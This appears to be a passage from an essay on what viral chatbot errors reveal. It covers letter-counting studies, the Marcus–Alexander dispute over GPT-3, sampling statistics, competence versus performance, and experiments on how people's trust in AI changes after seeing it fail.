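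People can also mistake random variation in a chatbot's answers for a fix. In January 2022, Gary Smith, an economist who writes critically about AI, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with eyes closed. Four attempts produced contradictory answers. When Smith tried again in March, the model gave the same sensible answer twice, and its replies to some other questions improved overnight. Smith concluded that OpenAI's contractors were correcting the answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, repeated the accusation but later added OpenAI's denial and Smith's admission that he had been mistaken. One reader had repeatedly asked GPT-3 another of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. Some replies chose the match, and one accepted either. Random sampling alone could therefore make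 an answer seem to improve from one day to the next.

### Repairs to a type of error

Researchers need questions that the model has not seen to find out whether a fix covers a whole type of error. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as a preliminary to the online shopping study in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They asked six models without tools five letter-counting questions, each 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with reasoning set to high. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it.

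One question was how many r's are in "raspberry", and another was how many w's are in "waspbewwy", which is "raspberry" with every r changed to a w. The answer to both is three, and the counted letters are in the same positions.

| Model | "raspberry", reasoning off | "waspbewwy", reasoning off | All five questions, off | All five, on | Visible answers that spell out the word, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
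| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 77% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 74% | 100% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 33% | 96% | 0.4% |

GPT-5.4's results without reasoning are what one would expect from a model that remembers the answer for the real word. But memory cannot explain all of them, because GPT-5.4 also counted the five b's in the made-up "baspbebbby" correctly 90 times. With reasoning, it was right about all three words every time. This is much better evidence of a general fix than a correct answer about "strawberry", although five questions is a small sample.

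The Claude models did not need the reasoning setting, because they usually spelled the word out in the visible answer even with it off. The two GPT models almost always replied in one short sentence. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that the less a model already spelled words out, the more it gained from reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fits this less well, since it spelled the word out in about two-thirds of its answers and still scored slightly below GPT-5.4. But the comparison shows that "reasoning off" means different things at different companies, which complicates any claim that a particular model fails without reasoning.

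Reasoning also requires more computation, which helps explain why the errors persist in fast products. GPT-5.4 typically used about 90 extra tokens for each letter count, and the two Gemini models used about 280, for an answer that could be a single word.

Reasoning only partly fixes other errors. Reasoning models still got many of the altered puzzles wrong, and some still recommended walking to the car wash. A model also cannot work out how long someone has been running by reasoning alone.

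Tools are more dependable for tasks a simple program can do, such as counting letters and timing, but they help only if the product uses them. OpenAI's o4-mini did not use its image tools for most of the questions about five-legged dogs and other altered pictures. Search tools can also introduce errors from the pages they find.

Adding an instruction can also fix a type of error, but the effect depends on the rest of the prompt. In Jo's first car wash experiment, all 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were still wrong after it was told what role to play. With the STAR method, 17 were right. Adding facts about the user raised that to 19, and adding retrieved background material raised it to 20, though differences this small could be due to chance.

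The interview product that first answered "drive" was by then using different instructions. Jo points out that the long version in the follow-up study, which mostly produced "walk", was not the one behind the original answer. This kind of fix can therefore disappear when someone edits the prompt for another reason. It can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues found that some instructions made models act on conditions that did not apply.

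A generally better model can reduce many types of error at once, but a newer version isn't better at everything. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, which felix089 posted to Hacker News for Opper, GPT-5 was usually right, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were. The newer models may have reasoned less at their default settings, but a user who kept those settings would still have seen a right answer turn into a wrong one.

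### The dispute over GPT-3's failures

People were arguing about what such repairs prove before ChatGPT existed. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, wrote fluently but had a poor grasp of reality. In one example, a thirsty person absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

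Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published the results of all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, an acquaintance who had access, ran the tests for them. He ran most examples twice, once with random sampling turned off and once with it on.

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *My Bet* that such lists go out of date. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and counted five to seven right answers. He then scored it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's own wording, and found no sign that it had. He thought critics kept presenting some task as proof that a model lacked real intelligence, then moved on to a slightly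 harder one when a bigger model managed it.

Alexander also disputed some of the failures. Marcus had faulted GPT-2 for continuing "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", when most people from Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. Alexander answered that Americans writing in English rarely mention that they speak it, so "Spanish" is a reasonable guess for the next word. When he reworded the prompt to ask about a typical person's first language, the newer model chose English. His objection is fair when the model being tested only continues text, but weaker when someone has asked a chatbot for advice.

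In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that later models had corrected many of the examples but thought the underlying problems remained, including poor reasoning about physical objects, living things and other people. He blamed the lack of a model of the world, which he thought more text would not supply, and suggested that OpenAI might have added his examples to its training data. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many such failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed, but he disagreed that such failures pointed to a permanent limit.

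In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 of the 2020 examples on a newer version of GPT-3. It succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, but some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered that six frogs on a log become seven when two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

They pointed out that Alexander could not have noticed this, because he had retested only prompts that the older models had failed. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time, at random. Someone who retests the 50 or so that it missed will see about 25 right answers and may conclude that the model has improved, even though it has not changed.

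Their comparison also has weaknesses. With 80 examples, a five-point rise could easily be chance, and the authors graded the answers themselves by a strict standard. In one story, a person stirs lemonade with a napkin, and GPT-3 continued it by having the napkin fall apart and get all over the person's shirt. The authors marked this wrong, though many readers would accept it. They also noted that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers, an improvement that the success rate hardly reflects. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis described a further set of results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure".

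GPT-4 came out in 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, a discussion forum post, reports that it answered all 15 of the prompts Alexander had used. One commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained it on those prompts. Another replied that the published articles paired Marcus's prompts with GPT-3's bad answers, so training on those pages alone would be unlikely to improve a model's answers. A third had changed a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. These informal checks make it less likely that memorization explains the whole improvement, but they do not rule it out for individual prompts.

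Alexander and Marcus had the same argument again about images. Alexander had bet a reader in 2022 that AI would learn to combine objects correctly in a picture by June 2025, and he declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but not the general claim. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He argued that success on prompts that have been public for years proves little, because developers can train a model on close copies of them. He predicted that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

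In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post about it *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 term critical of language models, and Aaronson had to add a note explaining that he was being ironic.

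Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work and that it depended on Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Few other fields have anything similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's much broader conclusion that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky both think checkable answers matter, but they disagree about how much other work can be checked this way. Letter counts certainly can be, so difficulty in checking answers cannot explain why some products still get them wrong.

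Marcus's criticism has also changed. In 2022 he argued that language models had no real understanding and that larger ones would not acquire it. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he acknowledges "an argument that things are improving" but doubts that improvement will come fast enough to justify what companies are spending.

The examples from 2020 were poor evidence of a lasting limit, since GPT-4 correctly answered the ones that people retested within three years. A commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested a better test of Marcus's broader claim. If some class of everyday problems is permanently hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark of them that new models keep failing. Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions modelled on viral errors comes close to that test. The best models answered nearly all the questions correctly on a single attempt, which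 is evidence against a permanent inability, at least for the problems people have thought to include. The models did worse when they had to answer consistently, so the evidence supports Marcus's complaint about reliability better than his claim about understanding.

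## What a single failure can and cannot prove

Marcus and Alexander argued over examples that a critic had sought out. The failures that spread online are an even more selective sample, because people post the answers that amuse them and ignore the rest.

### How sharing selects errors

Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and users share one in a thousand of its errors. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any popular product.

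| Error rate | Errors per day | Shared failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The second error rate is a hundred times higher than the first, but even at the first rate, the chance of a day without anyone sharing a failure is only about 1 in 22,000. Seeing one screenshot barely helps anyone tell the two rates apart, because one was almost certain to appear in either case.

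Counting screenshots doesn't help much in estimating how often a chatbot errs, because nobody knows what proportion of errors people share. Ten screenshots a day could come from a chatbot that errs once in 1,000 answers and whose users share one error in 100,000, or from one that errs more often and whose users share a smaller proportion of its errors. The proportion depends on the type of error, since a miscounted letter is far more likely to spread than a wrong birthday.

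A random sample avoids this problem because funny answers are no more likely to enter it than dull ones. Suppose someone checks n random answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible error rate, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An error-free sample of 300 answers therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 answers put it below about 1 in 1,000. A sample of 3,000 would usually distinguish the two rates in the table, because it would contain three errors on average at the higher rate and probably none at the lower rate.

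The result applies only to the kind of answer sampled. Opper asked each model the car wash question ten times, always in the same wording. The 3/n shortcut is rough for so few runs. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%, so a model that was right all ten times could still fail that question about a quarter of the time.

Reports of AI successes are also selective. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao said of AI's results in mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote this remark in *FrontierMath Erdős* and call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

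To count successes against a known number of attempts, they chose 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI systems each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. By the same rule as before, a system that solves none of 68 could still solve about 4% of similar problems, so the test does not establish that Astra is better than the rest. Bloom also picked the problems for their difficulty, so the low scores are weak evidence about performance on easier mathematics. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports success rates of 1% to 2% in a database of earlier attempts at Erdős problems.

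### What a repeatable failure establishes

In July 2026, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. One counterexample was enough to disprove the conjecture because it was a claim about every case. Similarly, a reproducible miscount refutes the claim that a chatbot can do everything an educated adult can. It does not refute the claim that the chatbot is right 99% of the time, because a chatbot that accurate would still make ten million errors a day if it gave a billion answers.

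A repeatable failure is also useful because others can change one thing at a time to see what affects the result. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recommends this kind of error analysis in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. In one of her examples, GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unusual piece of text than on an equivalent task with a more common answer. One would expect this from a system that learned by predicting text.

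The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes another type of error, using a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, and the size of the five kiwis is irrelevant. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this added than on the originals. A screenshot of one wrong total could not have shown that the weakness affects many problems, but this comparison did.

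### Competence and performance

A system may have an ability but fail to show it on a particular occasion. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, the behaviour. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines have mostly neglected this distinction.

An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, babies may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers show them a puppet show, they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

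Some failures are still evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee named Nim and teach him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Signing didn't require him to speak, so his failure makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn a language.

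Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. As an example of the second, he describes image-recognition software that labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". The software had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with it more often than chance would predict. His examples mostly concern images, but the idea also applies to letter counting. A comparable test would show people the token numbers for "strawberry" instead of the word and demand an immediate answer.

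Language models can also fail because of how a test asks for the answer. Mitchell cites a 2024 experiment by Hu and Frank in which fairly small models did badly when asked to say whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they assigned to the sentences showed that they could tell the difference.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that performance can be a misleading sign of competence, whether it is good or bad. A student can pass by cheating, or fail because of anxiety despite knowing the material. They find that language model researchers apply this distinction between performance and competence almost exclusively to successes, and seldom ask whether a wrong answer hides real ability.

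In July 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) told users of GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed, Gwern usually found another prompt or setting that worked. A failure with one prompt therefore does not show that the model would fail with a different one.

A correct answer is good evidence of knowledge only when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when the question asks for a birthday or a long proof. If a question has two possible answers and a model guesses at random, four attempts will include at least one right answer about 94% of the time.

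Rewording a prompt may also give the answer away. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans could not answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping. Someone who keeps rewording a question until the chatbot gets it right can supply a similar cue without noticing.

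*Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability. A model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. Under this definition, a single answer, right or wrong, proves little. But people can disagree about which conditions are suitable. An ability that appears only with an expert's prompt, for example, doesn't help a user who types an ordinary question.

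### The case that errors reveal missing understanding

If someone can always blame the prompt, no failure can count against a model. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that some failures do count, because no person who had answered the other questions as the model did would make the same mistakes.

They argue that a few exam questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

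In the paper's notation, an interpretation f sorts all possible definitions and examples of a concept into valid and invalid ones. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of test items, S, for which the following is true:

if f is in F, and f agrees with f\* on every item in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. But a language model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it can answer all those questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't.

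Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, write new examples and edit existing ones. The reported failure rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing. The researchers doubled the classification figure so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which means the models classified about 28% of the examples wrongly.

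A correct definition may be too easy a test of understanding, since a student can memorize one. The researchers therefore simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions.

The paper also tests whether models contradict themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, but 32% of the time for GPT-4o and under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

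In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. A model can therefore look almost perfectly consistent in one of these tests and quite inconsistent in the other, so it is hard to treat either as a measure of general understanding.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and the rhyming example is convincing. But many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may disagree with experts about whether a Reddit post contains it. Some of the 40% could reflect a lack of skill or debatable cases. The models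 tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates do not describe GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of gap between competence and performance. Models and people had to infer a rule from grids of coloured cells, state it and apply it to a new grid. When models solved a text version of a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules fitted only by luck or relied on the numbers that stood for the colours.

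When the same models were given the puzzles as images, they were much less accurate, but in some cases they stated the right rule and then misjudged something like the size of the grid. So accuracy alone made the models look better at the text puzzles than they were, and worse at the image puzzles. The additional question was needed to tell whether a model that produced a wrong grid had found the rule.

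### Strong and weak results from the same system

OpenAI's o3 was one of the five models that almost always miscounted the legs of Vo and colleagues' altered animals, but a pre-release version of o3 had scored 87.5% on 100 abstract puzzles similar to Beger and colleagues' grids. This is an example of jagged capability, in which a system fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard. Karpathy called it "jagged intelligence" in 2024.

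Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains the pattern by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions that the model can answer, and between them it has to estimate from the nearest pylons on either side. At a point that is a metres from one pylon and b metres from the other, the uncertainty is:

uncertainty = ab / (a + b)

Suppose a model's weak spots are like the long gaps in a bridge where 2-metre and 8-metre gaps alternate. The average gap is 5 metres long. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Gans concludes that users meet a model's weak spots more often than its average quality would suggest.

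Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. Errors would shrink everywhere, but the longer gaps would still make up 80% of the distance the user travels. This may explain why benchmark scores can rise while surprising failures continue. The explanation is theoretical and assumes that the pylons are scattered at random, whereas developers can deliberately train a model on a known weakness.

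The word "jagged" describes the pattern without explaining it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) makes this point and adds that, in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out.

The contrast between AI's successes and failures was especially sharp in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July, the same month that ChatGPT Voice counted two e's in "seventeen". These were different systems, but a single model could show the same contrast, because people hear about its best attempts at mathematics and its worst attempts at spelling.

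Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 1% of attempts and miscounts a certain word in 1% of attempts. Over 300 attempts at each, the chance of at least one proof is about 95%, and so is the chance of at least one miscount. The proof checker Lean can pick out a valid proof, so nobody needs to see the failed attempts. In a chatbot conversation without such a check, the user sees the miscount and may post it. Neither result shows how the model usually performs on either task.

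People expect a chatbot that fails at a simple task to fail at harder ones because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove theorems can almost always count letters. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this expectation does not carry over to AI. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Since there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them, they deny that a single scale can rank all intelligent systems. A bizarre error therefore doesn't disprove broad ability any more than a high IQ score proves it. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

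The comparison with illusions is fair for a single error, but it would not excuse a chatbot that failed at a large share of everyday tasks. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, each additional kind of failure makes a system's intelligence less general. Results on one task can also be evidence about closely related tasks. A model that often miscounts the letters in one word will probably miscount them in some others, even if this is no evidence about its algebra.

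AI systems can also respond to failure differently from people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a chess endgame task in which Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, repeatedly failed but kept using the same strategy. It could have written a program to check its proposed positions with a chess library it had already loaded. People can often work around a weakness they know about, so they may wrongly assume that a capable AI system will do the same.

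### A checklist for shared failures

The following questions help judge what a screenshot or video proves. Several apply Mitchell's advice to vary the questions, test other explanations and analyse the errors.

- Is it real? A link to the conversation or repetition by unconnected people is good evidence, whereas one failed attempt to repeat the error is weak evidence of a fake.
- Which product and model gave the answer, on what date and in which mode? The chatbot's own statement about its model is not reliable.
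- What came before the question? Earlier messages or hidden instructions can change the answer, and a short clip may leave them out.
- How often does the error occur in new conversations? Anyone who reports a rate should give the number of attempts, including the successful ones.
- Does the error survive a change of names, numbers or wording? A minimal pair also shows whether the model notices when the right answer changes.
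- How do people do on the same question under the same conditions?
- Does the model succeed in reasoning mode, with a suitable tool or when someone asks directly about the fact it missed? If so, it may have the knowledge and fail to use it, but the follow-up must not give the answer away.
- What claim is the failure supposed to refute? One example can disprove "always", but "usually" requires a representative sample.
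- What would the same type of error cost in ordinary use, and would the user notice it?

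## Experiments on how people judge AI after seeing it fail

People who see a chatbot fail rarely know how often it makes mistakes or which model produced the answer, but they may still change their opinion of it. Several experiments have measured this change. The earliest discussed here was published in 2015, years before ChatGPT, and involved a statistical formula.

### Algorithm aversion

A driver who chooses a bad detour and arrives 20 minutes late will probably trust their own judgement again the next day, but might stop using a GPS device that chose the same detour. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people are less forgiving of algorithms than of humans.

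In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They used real applications to predict how successful each student had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups:

- One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students, with the true results.
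- Another made its own predictions and saw the true results.
- A third did both.
- A control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions about ten more students or on the model's. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

The model made smaller errors than the participants and would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own errors did not similarly reduce their willingness to rely on themselves. The researchers called this pattern algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm more readily than a person after seeing both make equal errors.

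Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because its predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average. This may have disappointed participants who had heard that it was sophisticated. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.63 among people who had seen both the model's predictions and their own. The latter group's confidence in their own predictions was almost the same, at 2.66. But most people who were equally confident in the model and themselves still bet on their own predictions, especially if they had seen the model's errors.

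Another possible explanation is that people already know their own weaknesses, so seeing 15 more of their own errors teaches them little. A later study addressed this by having 354 people choose between the model and a stranger. Seeing the stranger's errors did lower confidence in the stranger, from 3.11 to 2.79. Even so, people again became less willing to choose the model after seeing its record.

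In the largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 1,036 people to rank US states by number of airline passengers. Human errors were almost twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model's predictions still put people off using it. The researchers ran this study to repeat an earlier one, partly because some similar experiments had given weaker results. The size of the effect may therefore depend on the details of the experiment. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

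Participants in these studies saw many predictions for a single task. A chatbot can attempt thousands of tasks, so someone who sees it fail at one has to decide what that failure implies about the others.

### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects including mathematics, literature, law and business.

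Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates. To find pairs that did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the judgments they had collected and used it to choose more promising pairs. They repeated this over seven stages, so the data contain far more changes of mind than random pairs would have produced.

Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. When the researchers used BERT to predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs of questions, the average probability that someone would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Real people's judgments followed the same pattern. One pair had a basic question about colour followed by a complex one about chemistry. A right answer about colour would probably not change what people expected in chemistry, but a wrong one might. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount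 the r's in "strawberry" may likewise expect it to do worse on harder tasks.

People can also infer too much from a right answer, so a more capable model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. If a user works out that the first model can do only arithmetic and uses it for nothing else, all its answers will be right. If the user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and then uses it equally often for all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

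To test this on real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's performance:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is the probability that people give to a correct answer. α sets how much an error matters. It is 1 for someone who would use a model only when at least 50% sure it will answer correctly, and 99 for someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that the best possible score is 1.

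| Model | Users who need to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of eight models for the least cautious users and the worst for the most cautious. But the scores for the most cautious users, in the last column, differ very little. These scores depend almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and roughly equal the average doubt people had about those answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people gave its wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right. They gave the wrong answers from Alpaca, a much weaker model, about a 61% chance. The researchers used 500 sampled pairs and gave no margin of error with these scores.

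The rescaling also removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer errors. The last column therefore suggests that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of Alpaca, a far weaker model. It doesn't show that cautious users would be better off with Alpaca. Even the evidence about anticipating errors is indirect, because the test used BERT's predictions of what people would think. The models are also old, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's expectations may change as they learn more about AI.

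### Failures on easy tasks

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that failures on easy tasks are so damaging because people judge AI as they would judge a person, and assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They call this "human projection".

The assumption works well for students. Suppose a good student fails 2% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be good or weak, then sees the student get one question wrong. If the question was easy, the probability that the student is weak rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. If it was hard, it rises only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or 60%.

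This reasoning can mislead when the "student" is an AI system with different strengths. Dreyfuss and Raux describe how difficult a task seems to be for AI as a mixture:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

When λ is 1, people judge the task entirely by human standards. When it is 0, they judge its difficulty for AI correctly.

The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. In August 2023, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 solved 82% of them, and its success did not depend on how hard people found the problem. But the 911 people who predicted its results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

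In the next stage, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on another problem, and estimated again. About 9% of people had failed the easy problems used for this test, compared with 77% for the hard ones. As predicted, ChatGPT's failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate more than failure on a hard one, but the difference was modest, at about five percentage points according to the researchers' regression. Success on a hard problem raised the estimate about 13 points more than success on an easy one, so people were more impressed by success on a hard problem than disappointed by failure on an easy one.

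Another experiment suggests that making AI seem human strengthens this tendency. The AI solved 66% of both grade-school and high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The best choice was therefore to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI. After 60 practice rounds with feedback, participants decided who should handle each type. When the AI was presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, 34% of participants gave it both types and 55% made the best choice. When it was presented as a "black box", those shares were 15% and 73%.

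Only 117 people took part in that version. In an earlier version with 309 people, the researchers also found that fewer participants gave the black box everything, but they did not find that more of them made the best choice. They suspected that people had misjudged which problems were hard, so they labelled the problems more clearly in the second version. Neither version used speech, but if the explanation for the effect is right, a chatbot that talks like a person, as ChatGPT Voice does, may encourage people to judge it like one.

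### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked. Its typical error is to give a good answer to a different question.

Some of these errors are more understandable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but related. Advice on brands of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers asked parents to rate real errors of this kind by how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. They then selected five pairs of conversations. In each pair, users had asked essentially the same question and received equally useless answers, one much stranger than the other.

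The 905 participants in the main experiment were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Each read five conversations between other people and Dewey. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained understandable errors for one group and strange errors for the other.

| | Understandable errors | Strange errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
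| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell in both groups after the errors, but the fall was 75% larger in the group that saw the strange ones. That group's expectations of the chatbot's accuracy also fell 80% more than the other group's. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

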